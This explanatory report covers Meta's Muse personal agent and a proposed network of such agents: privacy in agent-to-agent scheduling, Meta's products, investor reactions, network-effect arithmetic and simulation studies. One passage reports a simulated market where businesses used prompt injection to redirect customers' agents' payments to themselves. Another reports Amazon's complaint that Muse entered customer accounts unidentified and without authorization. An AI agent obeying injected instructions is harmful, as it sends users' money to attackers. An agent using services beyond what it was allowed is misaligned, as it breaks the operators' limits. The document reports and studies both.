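Finding an evening when all three are free can be hard. If each is free on a random half of evenings, any given evening suits all three with a probability of (½)³, or one in eight. The chance that at least one evening works is then 1 − (⅞)⁷, or about 61%, over one week and 85% over two. For a party of seven, the chance over two weeks is only about 10%. So the agents will often have to ask which commitments could move, which is more intrusive than asking which evenings are free. Carla's Muse could answer with a number, say a difficulty of eight out of ten for moving Wednesday's commitment, without mentioning the therapist.

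Facts can leak even when no agent states them. If Ana's Muse asks about fourteen evenings one at a time, Ben's yes-or-no answers show when he is free for the whole fortnight. If Ben's Muse turns down every restaurant above €30 a head, Ana's Muse can infer his budget. Ben's Muse could reveal less about his schedule by offering two or three evenings and then refusing further questions. Ana's Muse could ask both guests for a spending limit and tell Ana only the lower one, though with two guests she might guess whose it was.

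This last arrangement assumes that Ana's Muse can withhold information from Ana, and nothing Meta has described would allow that. She can read a log of everything her Muse does, and she can ask it why Ben can't do Wednesday. Unless Meta lets a Muse hold information that its owner can't see, Ben has to assume that Ana can find out anything his Muse shares with hers. Letting a Muse do this would also be uncomfortable, since Ana's own agent would be keeping things from her on someone else's behalf.

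Confirming the dinner is a different problem. Ben may approve Thursday at lunchtime, then accept something else before Carla looks at her phone in the evening. Database engineers deal with the same problem using two-phase commit, in which every party first agrees to hold a place and the coordinator confirms only when all of them have agreed. The Muses could hold Thursday until, say, nine o'clock and then release it. Each person would then need to approve only twice, first to share their free evenings and then to accept the dinner. A Muse might even hold an evening without asking, if its owner was happy for it to make small commitments.

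In the September interview about restaurant bookings, Zuckerberg proposed training the model to judge what is private with ordinary social sense. Other designers would rather put limits in the software around the model. Baur (2026), in *Principal Agent Protocol (PAP)*, proposes a protocol, unrelated to Poppy despite its name, for agents that deal with each other under human control. Each agent would carry a signed mandate from its owner, and the protocol would restrict what the agent could disclose. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Human Context Protocol* has a similar aim. It would keep a person's preferences in a store that the person controls and release them according to who is asking, for what purpose and with what consent.

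With fixed rules, Ben knows in advance what his Muse can share, and a cleverly worded message can't get it to share more. But he would have to foresee what matters. If he blocked all health information, his Muse couldn't mention the shellfish allergy, and Ana might book an oyster bar. A well-trained model would pass on "no shellfish" without the reason, though it might misjudge another case that a rule would have handled correctly. Meta could combine the two by setting firm limits on a few things, such as medical records and home addresses, and letting the model use its judgment on the rest.

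Once the three have settled on Thursday, Ana's Muse has to book a table, perhaps through Poppy. Ana can control what her Muse does at the restaurant because she is the customer there. Ben can't, even though information about his allergy is about to go from his Muse to Ana's and then to a company he has never dealt with. The kitchen only needs to know that one guest can't eat shellfish, so Ana's Muse can leave out his name.

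## How the network fits Meta's apps, glasses and business tools

To arrange that dinner, Ana's Muse needs a record that Ben is her friend and a way to contact his Muse. Meta already provides much of this for people. Its apps record who knows whom, carry messages between people and put them in touch with companies. As of early December 2026, Muse used only a small part of this. In the table below, "plausible" marks a link that would make sense but that Meta doesn't appear to have announced.

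| What Meta has | What Muse could do with it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | Take requests from its owner in a chat | Running |
| Facebook and Instagram profiles | Learn about its owner, including from saved reels | Running |
| Friend lists and contacts | Find the Muses of people its owner knows | Plausible |
| Messenger | Take requests, or write to its owner's friends | Plausible |
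| Facebook Marketplace | Buy and sell secondhand goods | Plausible |
| Meta Business Agent | Order from small firms | Both agents running, a link between them plausible |
| Smart glasses | Hear requests and see what the wearer sees | Announced for November, release unclear |
| Muse Charm, a pendant | Hear requests without a phone in hand | On sale |

### Friends and contacts

Meta's apps have 3.64 billion daily users, so a billion Muses would require more than a quarter of those people to get one. *Meta launches $299 Muse Charm AI pendant as Zuckerberg expands wearables push* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Meta recently put Muse's monthly users at more than 10 million. That is about one for every 360 daily users of the apps, though most of those daily users live in countries where Muse hasn't launched.

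WhatsApp is probably the easiest way to reach more of them, because they can message Muse there without installing another app. But in that chat, Muse sees only what its owner writes to it. Friends arrange dinners in their own chats, which WhatsApp encrypts so that only the participants' devices can read them, while Muse runs in Meta's data centers. At the launch, Meta didn't describe a way for Muse to join such chats, so Ana might have to forward Ben's message saying he was free on Thursday.

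Muse could also find other Muses through Meta's records of who knows whom. Facebook friendships suit this best, because both people have confirmed them. An Instagram user can follow a singer who has never heard of them, and a WhatsApp contact may be a plumber whose number someone saved years ago. If Ana has 200 Facebook friends, about seven would have a Muse at October's rate of one in thirty. Meta could show her those seven and let her invite the ones she trusts. But she would then know that all seven use Muse, which some of them might prefer to keep private.

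Meta didn't mention friend lists or Messenger in its launch announcement. If Meta releases Trusted Network, people may be able to invite contacts without Meta suggesting any. Meta has also bought Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but agents post there in public, so it wouldn't give Ana a private way to reach Ben.

### Strangers on Marketplace

Facebook Marketplace, where people sell things to others nearby, may be a better place to start than dinner parties. Much of the work there is dull messaging about whether a bike is still available, whether the seller would take less and when the buyer could collect it. Two agents could do most of that. A sale requires only two people to have a Muse, and the buyer can choose among sellers. If 60 people nearby are selling bikes and one in thirty sellers has a Muse, a buyer's Muse would find two others to deal with on average. A dinner for seven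 would almost never work at that level of use, because everyone would need a Muse.

Haggling would be the hard part. If the seller would accept $250 and the buyer would pay $300, any price in between suits both. But each Muse has to hide its owner's limit from the other, even though both run on Meta's computers.

At the launch, Meta listed getting more money for a car as one of Muse's jobs, but it didn't say where Muse would sell the car. Muse could presumably open Facebook Marketplace in its browser, as it opens other sites, if its owner logged in and Facebook allowed it. The Personal Agent Protocol wouldn't help, because it covers dealings with companies.

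### Shops on WhatsApp

Meta has more in place for companies. It already runs a business messaging operation on WhatsApp and Messenger, as PYMNTS's *Meta Is Coming for Enterprise AI* notes, and in June 2026 it launched Meta Business Agent, an AI system that answers the messages. *Meta challenges OpenAI with global launch of AI business agents* quotes Zuckerberg as saying it would let a clothing shop in Birmingham or a bakery in São Paulo offer the same constant, personal service as a major brand.

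Earlier chatbots for businesses mostly followed fixed rules. Naomi Gleit, who leads Meta's expansion into business agents, wanted Meta's agent to take payments, make bookings and place orders. "We actually want to take actions now," she said, according to The Star's *Meta enters enterprise AI race with new business agent* (2026). Her statement describes an aim and doesn't show how many shops let the agent do these things.

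Suppose a woman wants a green coat in size 12. She can message the shop herself, and its Business Agent replies. If it could message the Business Agent, Muse would ask about the coat, check the return policy and bring her a price to approve. Meta doesn't appear to have said whether Business Agent deals with other agents or supports the Personal Agent Protocol.

A direct link would bring in businesses that the protocol leaves out. A company has to publish its protocol file on its own web domain, and a baker who takes orders through WhatsApp may not have one. *Meta's Smart Glasses Are Getting Its 'Muse' AI Agent* (Heaney, 2026) reports that Muse can make phone calls, so it could still call the bakery. But someone would have to stop work to answer, whereas Business Agent could take the order at any hour. Meta runs WhatsApp and both agents, so it could build the link without waiting for anyone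 else to adopt a standard.

Muse agents could burden shops with extra conversations. A person looking for a coat may message two shops before buying one, but a Muse could easily message twenty, so shops would hold twenty conversations for each sale instead of two. Each conversation uses computing, which Meta would have paid for itself at first because it initially let businesses use its business agent for free. It planned to introduce paid subscriptions within months, and shops that paid by use would have good reason to limit how many questions a Muse could ask.

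### The Enterprise Platform

In June, Meta also introduced a Business Agent Platform for larger companies that want to build their own agents to work with the software they already have. The Star reported that the platform connects to hundreds of outside systems, including Shopify, the customer service software Zendesk and the shopping site Shopee. A retailer's agent could look up a late order in one system and open a complaint in another, within limits the retailer sets.

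On 28 September, Meta started a division named Meta Enterprise Platform to "help businesses use AI to grow." Meta said in *Launching Meta Enterprise Platform* (2026) that Chirantan "CJ" Desai would join as Chief Enterprise Platform Officer. According to Telecompaper's *Meta to launch Enterprise Platform incorporating Muse AI and B2B messaging agent*, the division's first offering combines four products: Business Agent, the Muse chat interface, the programming tool Muse Code and an API for connecting to outside systems.

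Of these, Business Agent matters most to the network, because customers' Muses would deal with it. Companies could also use Muse itself. For example, an employee's Muse could order supplies from another firm's agent. That is an inference from the list of products.

Meta says it already works with hundreds of millions of businesses, but most are presumably small firms that use its apps to advertise or talk to customers. Selling software to a bank or an airline is different work. PYMNTS was skeptical about Enterprise Solutions, an earlier Meta unit under Gleit, and wrote that Meta was trying to turn an untested service into a standard product. The new division also competes with Sierra, Meta's main partner on the Personal Agent Protocol, since both sell customer service agents. Sierra has an interest in keeping the protocol open to every company's agents, while Meta would gain if its own agents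 worked best with each other.

### Muse on glasses

Meta's smart glasses already do much of what Muse would need to do on them. Meta's *AI glasses release notes* (2026) show that wearers can send messages through WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, connect a Google or Outlook calendar and, in the United States and Canada, have their email read aloud. Wearers of the version with a display can also search their contacts by voice. Meta AI, not Muse, handles spoken requests. It has used the same model as Muse, Muse Spark, since June, but it lacks Muse's cloud computer and ability to carry on with a long task.

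At Connect in September, Zuckerberg demonstrated Muse on the glasses. The wearer says "Hey Muse," or the name they gave their Muse, and makes a request. Muse then works in the background, as it does on a phone. Heaney lists Meta's examples, which include booking appointments, finding replacement parts, logging meals and buying something the wearer is looking at. Someone with a broken dishwasher could look at the cracked part and ask for a new one without knowing its name.

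Muse may replace the current assistant. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *Meta is working on making Muse its smart glasses assistant* that Jane Manchun Wong, who is known for finding unreleased features in apps, discovered a setting that makes Muse the default on connected glasses. If Muse also took over the assistant's links to contacts and messages, it would gain much of what it lacks on the phone. For example, Ana could ask it to message Ben on Messenger, and it would find the right Ben in her contacts.

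Zuckerberg said in October that people already love the glasses for music, calls, photos and help with hearing. According to Europa Press, he expects Muse to become the most important part of the experience over time, because wearers would have a personal superintelligence with them all day. This makes some sense, since Muse's suggestions depend on what it has access to, and glasses could show it things nobody would bother to describe in a message, such as a half-empty fridge. They also leave the wearer's hands free. But wearers didn't yet have the feature when he made this forecast, and the uses he listed show that people buy the glasses for other reasons. For some tasks, such as booking a flight, asking on a phone works nearly as well.

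Glasses could help more once Muses deal with each other. In the dinner example, Ben couldn't settle his evening plans until Carla looked at her phone. Her glasses could read out the invitation while she walked to the station, and she could answer at once. Payments would need more care because most of Meta's glasses have no display for checking a total, and it would be hard to review a €310 hotel booking by ear on a noisy street. Meta could let wearers accept invitations by voice but send anything involving money to their phones.

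It is unclear whether Muse reached the glasses on time. In September, Meta's official wording was "in the coming months," while Zuckerberg said "in the coming weeks" on stage. On 21 October he said November. On 3 December, Meta's *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (2026) described the company's new pendant as "the first physical device that helps you talk to your Muse," which would be an odd claim if Muse had been running on the glasses for weeks. This is weak evidence of a delay, though, because the title calls the pendant the first device made just for Muse, which would be true either way.

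The Charm costs $299 and is about the size of a stopwatch. It has two cameras, a microphone, a speaker and a 2-inch screen, and can send sound to earbuds or smart glasses. People can buy one by asking Muse. Sunil cites a CNBC report that presents the Charm as part of Zuckerberg's effort to depend less on Apple and other companies that control phone app stores. That would matter for a network because Apple could otherwise restrict how Muses on iPhones reach each other. The market for such devices looks poor so far. Two earlier AI wearables, the Humane AI Pin and the Friend pin, are no longer sold, and most people who might want a Charm already carry a phone that runs Muse.

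### Fewer people looking at ads

If Muse succeeds, it could damage the advertising business that funds it. Advertising has historically supplied about 98% of Meta's revenue. At that share, it would have brought in about $63 billion of the $64.6 billion that Veiga reports for the third quarter. Meta shows people ads while they scroll, and advertisers pay because some of those people buy. Muse carries no advertising, so if the woman looking for a green coat asks Muse to find it instead of spending half an hour on Instagram, she might miss dozens of ads.

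Ads could also lose value among people who keep scrolling through Meta's apps. If Muse chooses a coat for someone by price, size and reviews, an ad that person saw earlier has less influence on the sale, and the shop has less reason to pay for it. Meta also sells ads that open a chat with a business, but Muse wouldn't need to click one if it could write to the shop's Business Agent directly.

The effect could also go the other way. In Meta's dinner example, Muse turns a recipe reel on Instagram into a grocery list, and a purchase could easily follow. Someone who sees a coat in an ad could tell Muse to buy it, which is easier than filling in a checkout form, so more ads might lead to sales. People who finish their errands faster may also spend some of the extra time on Instagram. Meta's results can't yet show which effect is larger. Its revenue rose 26% in the third quarter, but Muse was available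 for only the last three weeks, and only to a tiny share of Meta's users.

Meta risks losing advertising revenue, and a 1% drop would cost it about $630 million a quarter. If Meta took a 2% fee on purchases, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would earn $4 on a $200 purchase and need nearly 160 million such purchases a quarter to make up the loss.

Meta doesn't seem to have said how much ad viewing it expects to lose, but its executives have talked about other sources of revenue. On launch day, Wang told Axios that Meta was exploring ways to earn money from commerce, alongside subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. By October, Zuckerberg was saying merchants would pay a fee. Siddiqui reports that Meta is also developing its own wallet for Muse, based on its Meta Pay service, which could give it a role in the payments that Stripe now handles. Meta could also make up for lost ad revenue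 by using Muse to improve the ads in its other apps, but it has promised to keep people's conversations with Muse out of its ad systems.

Meta could also argue that it has little choice but to build a shopping agent. If people let agents shop for them, they will see fewer ads whichever company's agent they use, and Meta will earn fees only if they use Muse. This is a good reason if such agents would spread anyway. But Meta is also speeding up their spread by making Muse free and putting it in WhatsApp, where people who had never considered using an agent will come across one.

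## How investors and commentators received the plan

Many investors and reviewers already had an opinion of Muse before they heard about the network. Meta's shares jumped in September, and much of the praise and criticism dates from that month, when Zuckerberg was still describing one agent working for one person. Few commentators seem to have discussed the network directly after 21 October, and Meta's share price movements that week had several other likely causes.

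### The September rally

Meta's shares rose 11.43% to $741.25 on Monday 21 September, according to *Meta jumps 11% as investors bet on its Muse agent* (Dina, 2026). Muse had just overtaken ChatGPT and Claude in Apple's download rankings. That morning, Wells Fargo analyst Ken Gawrelski had raised the bank's price target for Meta from $640 to $796. A price target is an estimate of what a share will be worth, usually a year ahead. Gawrelski wrote that Meta "now has a story to tell" on AI.

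Investors had spent the year asking what Meta's AI spending would buy. In April, the shares fell 9% after hours when Meta set out its spending plans and reported its first ever drop in daily users. Analysts at the brokerage Jefferies wrote that before Muse, investors had "completely dismissed" the idea that Meta could release a personal agent, and had favored Google's parent company, Alphabet. Part of the September rise in Meta's shares was therefore probably relief that the company had a popular AI product.

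In the most quoted forecast, J.P. Morgan analysts wrote that Muse had the "potential to become the most widely used consumer AI application since ChatGPT," but added that it was still early. KSL's *Wall Street expects Meta's AI agent to shape into a new revenue*, a Reuters story from 22 September, reports that they cited demand for what Muse does, Meta's ability to put it in front of a huge audience, and a free version that made it easy to try and to keep using.

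Early download figures supported this. The research firm Apptopia counted 2.8 million downloads of the Muse app in its first 12 days. On a like-for-like basis, it put Muse at 1.8 million and ChatGPT's app at 1.3 million over the same period. The comparison favors Muse, though, because ChatGPT had been available on the web for about six months before its app launched, and many of its users didn't need the app.

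Jefferies estimated that subscriptions would bring in $10.8 billion a year if Muse had a billion users by the end of 2027 and at least 3% of them paid. Reaching a billion users is the most demanding assumption. The estimate works out to 30 million subscribers paying an average of $30 a month. With plans at $20 and $100, about one subscriber in eight would have to choose the more expensive one.

Even then, subscriptions would bring in much less than advertising. Meta's ads earn roughly $69 a year per daily user of its apps, compared with $10.80 per Muse user in the Jefferies scenario. Zuckerberg has said that Muse could eventually earn more per user than the apps do. A 2% fee on purchases, again only an illustration, would close the gap if each of those billion people bought about $2,900 worth of goods a year through Muse. The supporters' case for a large new source of income therefore depends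 much more on shopping than on subscriptions.

The enthusiasm spread to chipmakers, including AMD and Intel. Michael O'Rourke, a strategist at the trading firm JonesTrading, said investors saw Muse as good news for makers of CPUs, the general-purpose processors that were already in short supply. Each user's virtual machine needs processors even when the language model is idle, and Meta has to pay for them.

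By 22 September, 57 of the 64 brokerages covering Meta rated its shares "buy" or better. Their median price target was $760, only 2.5% above Monday's close. On those figures, the typical broker thought the shares had already made most of their gains, though some analysts may not have updated their targets.

### The share price after the October call

Meta's shares rose in after-hours trading on 21 October. Veiga reported a gain of 2.9%, while MarketWatch's *Meta's stock rises as investors glimpse an opportunity* (2026) reported an initial rise of more than 4% that settled at 2%. Phillips (2026) reported in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that the shares were down 7% by the end of the next day.

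The table shows closing prices, which leave out after-hours trading. The prices marked "about" follow from the reported percentage changes.

| Closing price on | Meta's shares | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 September | about $665 | Muse had been available for ten days |
| 21 September | $741.25 | Muse led the app rankings and Wells Fargo raised its target |
| 21 October | $697.52 | Meta had not yet published its results |
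| 22 October | about $649 | Investors had a full day to trade on the results and the call |

Neither the rise nor the fall in Meta's share price shows what investors thought of the network. Meta publishes its results before it speaks to analysts, so some of the evening's buyers may have acted before Zuckerberg mentioned the network. They also had other reasons to buy. Revenue was $1.26 billion higher than analysts expected, and the midpoint of Meta's forecast for the next quarter also beat their estimates. David Wagner of the investment firm Aptus Capital Advisors told MarketWatch that the growth showed AI spending was improving Meta's existing business. Jake Behan of the fund company Direxion thought investors liked the combination of growth and heavy AI investment. He thought they were giving Zuckerberg "some credit" for Muse, although Meta still had to prove that it could earn meaningful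 revenue from it.

Phillips attributes the fall to worries about the cost of data centers. Meta had raised the low end of its spending forecast for the year, declined to give one for 2027, and announced a new class of shares that it could sell to raise money. If Meta sold many of them, existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company.

The shares fell below their price before the September rally, though not below their price on the day Muse launched. This suggests that good news about Muse no longer outweighed investors' other concerns. But an investor who thought the network was an excellent idea could have sold shares that Thursday because of the cost of building it.

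### What analysts changed in their forecasts

On 22 October, Mark Shmulik of the research firm Bernstein raised his share price target for Meta from $800 to $850, and Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley kept his at $820. *Meta(META.US)AI商业化前景获华尔街看好* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 金融界, summarizes both analysts' notes. Nowak considers Meta one of the most attractive investments in consumer AI, and thinks the share price doesn't yet reflect the full long-term value of Muse, business agents and subscriptions. Shmulik stresses that Meta can spread Muse quickly to users and business customers because it already has both.

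Bernstein and Morgan Stanley barely raised their revenue forecasts for Meta. Bernstein's estimate for 2027 rose from $313.6 billion to $316.2 billion, or 0.8%, and Morgan Stanley's estimates for 2027 and 2028 rose by about 1%. Stronger advertising could explain both changes, since revenue in the latest quarter had beaten expectations by 2%. The new evidence about Muse seems to have added little to either firm's revenue forecasts for the next two years.

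The banks treat Muse as something closer to a valuable possibility, which is reasonable for a product that was six weeks old. Morgan Stanley also has an optimistic scenario in which Meta's shares are worth $1,000. That could happen if Muse grew faster than expected or if Meta's business agents, subscriptions or other AI services grew rapidly. An analyst can therefore recommend the shares without predicting that billions of people will use Muse, let alone that their agents will work together. In 金融界's account, neither note discusses a network, and none of the analysts MarketWatch quoted after the call mentioned one.

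Both banks also warned that Muse's first users may be unrepresentative, because they come disproportionately from the most valuable part of Meta's audience. Someone who tries a new AI agent in its first month and makes a $200 purchase may have more money and more patience with software than the next hundred million users. The average purchase could therefore fall as Muse spreads, even if total spending keeps rising.

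Jeffrey Wlodarczak of the research firm Pivotal set the highest price target that MarketWatch reported, $960, citing Muse's usage figures. Brent Thill of Jefferies expected investors to focus on how Meta would fund its plans.

### Reviewers and the question of usefulness

Some reviewers became enthusiastic after giving Muse real access. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, Lance Ulanoff describes letting Muse search an inbox, find an important message Ulanoff had missed, draft a reply and send it after they edited it together. Ulanoff, who named the agent Charlie, thinks its defining feature is that it keeps looking for ways to help without being asked. According to the full headline, personal agents will "probably" change the world. Gruber, the technology writer, called Muse "groundbreaking technically."

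Ulanoff called handing over the data "a fairly significant leap of faith," and most users hadn't shared nearly as much. Meta told investors that more than 30% of Muse users had connected at least one outside service. If the figure is close to 30%, more than two-thirds had connected none, so their Muses couldn't have found a missed message in an inbox. Some of them may have used Muse only for shopping, which it can do in its own browser. But the reviews that make the best case for Muse describe uses that only a minority had tried.

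TechRadar had published a very different opinion 16 days earlier. In *Mark Zuckerberg's Muse personal AI agent is a work accessory*, Moore (2026) writes that Muse was "designed by people who don't do real work" and "wants to take the life out of your life." Meta's own examples partly support both complaints. They include choosing a menu for friends and a child's Halloween costume, which some people enjoy and others find a chore. The favorite uses that Zuckerberg and Wang named, martial arts coaching and obscure teas, are a poor guide to what a nurse on night shifts would want from an agent.

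A defender could reply that users decide which tasks to hand over. The host who enjoys planning the menu can keep doing that and have Muse compare delivery times. Ulanoff's missed email is also a better test than the tea, since people in all kinds of jobs overlook messages, sometimes with bad consequences.

Newton (2026), in *Muse is having a moment*, asks whether consumer agents are "the future — or a mirage." Newton, who writes Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies, published the article the day after the September rally. The question is broader than Moore's complaint because it concerns every company's agents, not just Muse. If agents were a mirage, the early signs might still look much as they did in September, with many downloads, high rankings and excited reviews. It would become clear later, from whether people still gave their agents work after the novelty wore off.

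### Objections to Meta as the operator

Yildirim responded most directly to the network statement, writing on the technology site Gizmodo a few hours after the call. The article's subtitle suggests that Zuckerberg could call the network the "Museverse," a joke about the metaverse, the shared virtual world for which he renamed the company Meta in 2021. The comparison is partly fair, because the metaverse also needed many people to join before it was worth much to any of them. Unlike the metaverse, though, Muse can already do useful work for a person who knows nobody else with an agent.

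Yildirim argued that such a vague plan raised questions about data sharing, at a company with a poor record. Earlier that day, a judge in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading consumers about privacy in the Cambridge Analytica affair. Meta said it would appeal. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a quiz app that collected information about the people who installed it and their Facebook friends, most of whom had never seen the app.

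A network of Muses could recreate that problem, because anything Ben's Muse shares with Ana's is only as safe as the permissions and security on Ana's account. Meta has changed a great deal since the quiz app, but it has not publicly answered Yildirim's question about data sharing. Yildirim also lists complaints about privacy and security from Muse's first weeks.

Bode (2026), in *Meta's Latest AI Product Is A Terrifying And Hilarious Mess*, objects to Meta more strongly, calling it a "violently-unethical online ad monopoly" and arguing that Muse's cartoon avatar, Jolly, makes mass surveillance look cute. Bode concedes that agents might "theoretically" automate most low- and mid-level busywork. The objection would still apply if they did, because a more useful Muse would give people more reason to hand their data to Meta.

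Reece also distrusts advertising but was more hopeful about Muse. In Reece's view, a company funded by ads will always try to keep people scrolling, which leads to addiction and the spread of misinformation. Reece welcomed Meta's plan to charge for transactions because a company that earns a fee when an agent finishes a job has less reason to waste its users' time. But Reece warned that privacy would matter even more than on a social network.

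This hope depends on Meta keeping ads out of Muse. Muse still had no ads in October, but according to MarketWatch's account of the earnings call, Zuckerberg expected the Muse business to make money from ads, subscriptions and tools for online shops. MarketWatch does not specify whether he meant ads inside Muse or help for businesses that advertise elsewhere. Ads inside Muse would largely remove Reece's main reason for preferring it to Facebook.

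On the day of the September rally, Amazon, a competitor, said it hadn't authorized Muse to use its store and asked Meta to remove Amazon from the service. One of its complaints was that Muse didn't identify itself when it entered customers' accounts. Amazon has a commercial interest in how people shop, but its complaint could still be valid. Bode also cites the block.

### Five points of disagreement

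These reactions differ on five points, and someone can be hopeful about one and doubtful about the next:

- **Usefulness.** Ulanoff thinks an agent that watches for problems will change people's lives, while Moore thinks Meta has misjudged what people need help with. For the network, the question is whether agents would get more done together than apart.
- **Loyalty.** Reece expects fees to give Meta better incentives than ads do. But merchants would pay those fees, so a Muse might favor the shops that earn Meta the most.
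- **Safety.** Yildirim and Bode doubt that people should trust Meta with their accounts and private information. A network would extend that risk to information about their friends.
- **Access.** Analysts count on Muse being able to shop widely, and Amazon has already refused to let it in.
- **Cost.** Morgan Stanley sees income that the share price doesn't yet reflect, while the investors who sold on 22 October seem to have worried more about what Meta would spend first.

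## Whether agents achieve more by working together

Zuckerberg argues for the network by claiming that agents get more done when they cooperate and that a large network of them gets more done than a small one. Someone could believe that Ana's and Ben's Muses would arrange a dinner faster than Ana and Ben do, and still doubt that a billion more Muses would help them. Engineers and economists have argued about the effect of a network's size for decades. The evidence on cooperation is newer and comes mostly from simulations in which AI agents traded or made appointments for different people. None of the simulations described here included Muse.

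### How value grows with size

A service has a network effect when each user gets more from it as more people join. The simplest way to estimate this effect is to count the pairs of users who could interact. A network of *n* Muses has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 such pairs, so ten Muses make 45. Ten million Muses, roughly the number of accounts in October, make about 50 trillion pairs. A billion Muses, 100 times as many, would make about 500 quadrillion pairs, or about 10,000 times as many.

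Under Metcalfe's law, the value of a network grows with the square of its number of users, as it would if every pair of users were worth the same. In *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networking*, Metcalfe traced the law to a slide from about 1980 that he used to win over early adopters of Ethernet, a way of connecting the computers in an office. He was responding to *Metcalfe's Law Is Wrong* (Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly, 2006), which blamed the law for "the mad rush for growth and the neglect of profitability" during the internet bubble and proposed that value grows more slowly, in proportion to *n* log *n*.

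The slower rule makes sense if some contacts are worth much more than others. Suppose Ana's most useful contact is worth 1 to her, the next ½, the next ⅓ and so on. In a network of *n* users, the total value of her contacts grows roughly with the logarithm of *n*, so the total for all users grows roughly as *n* log *n*. Growth could be slower still if each person dealt with only a fixed number of others.

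| If value grows with | Total value, from 10 million to 1 billion Muses | Value to each user |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of useful contacts per person | 100 times as much | Unchanged |
| *n* log *n* | About 129 times as much | Up 29% |
| The number of pairs | About 10,000 times as much | 100 times as much |

Zuckerberg's claim should be compared with the last column, because a person who uses Muse doesn't benefit from the network's total value. Under *n* log *n*, growing from ten million Muses to a billion would make the network 29% more useful to each of them. The same hundredfold growth from ten members to 1,000 would make it three times as useful, so most of the benefit comes while the network is small. Metcalfe thought his law applied mainly to small networks approaching critical mass, the size at which joining becomes worthwhile. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Confronting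 the Limits of Networks*, he also warned that it might overestimate the value of very large networks.

The number of possible pairs of agents overstates the network's value because most pairs have no reason to interact. If each of a billion Muse agents dealt with 200 others, 100 billion pairs would interact, or one in five million of the possible pairs.

Extra members can also make a network worse. Brad Templeton, who refereed the 2006 article, argued in *On the refutation of Metcalfe's law* that junk messages, and too many serious ones to handle, eventually harm users more than new members help them. Muse could help by reading the junk for its owner. But agents also make it much easier to write to thousands of strangers, and Meta would pay for the computing used to write and read those messages.

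### Which tasks gain from a wider network

For a dinner, only the guests' Muses matter, so once nearly all of Ana's friends have one, further growth adds nothing.

Buyers of secondhand goods benefit from a wider network, though the benefit shrinks quickly for common items. Suppose the lowest prices that sellers would accept for a certain bike are spread evenly between $100 and $300. With *k* sellers, the lowest averages 100 + 200/(*k* + 1) dollars. That is $200 with one seller, $140 with four, $120 with nine and $102 with 99. The sellers also have to live close enough for the buyer to collect the bike.

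A network's size matters much more for rare things that are easy to send by post. If one person in 20 million would sell a missing lid from a discontinued teapot, a network of ten million has about a 39% chance of including such a seller. A network of a billion would have about 50. People can already find a teapot lid on eBay, but only if the owner has listed it. A Muse could ask its owner whether an unlisted lid is for sale.

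Group purchases require enough people in one place. Suppose a heating company offers a discount if 30 households in a town order new boilers in the same month, and one adult in a hundred there is interested. In a town of 20,000 adults, at October's rate of one Muse for every thirty adults, the agents would find about seven interested people. If half the adults had a Muse, the agents would find about 100. Agents could make such deals more common, since few people want to recruit 29 neighbors themselves.

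Size therefore seems a better argument for dense local networks than for a worldwide one, except in markets for unusual goods. The argument also assumes that the agents can do the work once they find each other.

### Agents that order from businesses

Microsoft's simulated market from October 2025 provides some of the best evidence that talking to other agents helps. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) gave an agent to each of 100 invented customers and 300 businesses. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version of the experiment and building contractors in another. In the restaurant version, a customer might want crispy flautas somewhere with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched a directory, wrote to restaurants, received offers and paid for one.

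The score for each purchase was the value of the order to the customer minus its price. The order was worth twice its average price if the restaurant met every requirement, and nothing if it missed one. For example, an order that usually costs $12 was worth $24, so a customer who bought it for $12 gained $12. If the customer required outdoor seating and the restaurant had none, the customer lost the $12.

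For comparison, Bansal and colleagues calculated what customers would get without conversation. One method chose at random among restaurants with the right dishes, and another chose the cheapest of these without knowing about seating or music. Agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did better than both methods because they could ask about details missing from the directory. When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching restaurants, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. At least in a simple market, then, agents can gain from talking to each other.

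The agents did worse when they had more options. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from three to 100, the total gain to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, although GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses on the longer list. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but its results didn't improve either. This counts against a plan based on scale, since a larger network gives each agent more options to sort through.

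Much of the trouble probably came from haste. When several businesses sent offers, the agents took the first one 60% to 100% of the time and almost never took the third. A restaurant could gain more by replying quickly than by cooking better or charging less. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the effect of longer lists comes partly from their own design, and some of it looks fixable. Meta could use ordinary software to make Muse wait for several offers and compare them side by side.

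The researchers also let some businesses cheat by adding fake awards, invented reviews and scare stories about competitors to their descriptions. Others used prompt injection, hiding instructions in text they expected customers' agents to read. These instructions often diverted every payment to the cheating business when the agents ran on GPT-4o or on two small open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the tricks.

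All the models in this experiment are more than a year old, and their makers have released much stronger ones. The large difference between GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 suggests that newer models may resist such tricks better. But the businesses' tricks were fairly crude, and real scammers would keep improving them.

### Agents that arrange meetings

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing Ana's dinner. Five agents each managed one person's calendar, which had 16 time slots and was hidden from the other agents. They had to schedule five meetings one after another, each involving three of the five people. The agents exchanged messages, moved less important appointments if necessary, and then each entered the meeting separately. A meeting counted only if all three chose the same slot and no earlier meeting ended up at different times for different people.

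Zou and colleagues tested seven models on 90 sets of calendars, all of which had a solution. When every appointment was equally easy to move, the models scheduled between 77% and 93% of their meetings. When some were harder to move than others, they scheduled between 77% and 84%. A person whose agent tried to arrange ten such meetings could therefore expect one or two to go unscheduled.

A simpler, older method that uses no AI did better than the language models. Each participant's program sends the organizer a number for how hard each slot would be to free up, and the organizer picks the slot with the lowest total. This method scheduled every meeting with two messages per participant, while the language models needed three or more. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the language models were instructed not to share such numbers and to describe difficulty only in words. A different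 program, which revealed nothing measurable about anyone's calendar, scheduled fewer than half the meetings.

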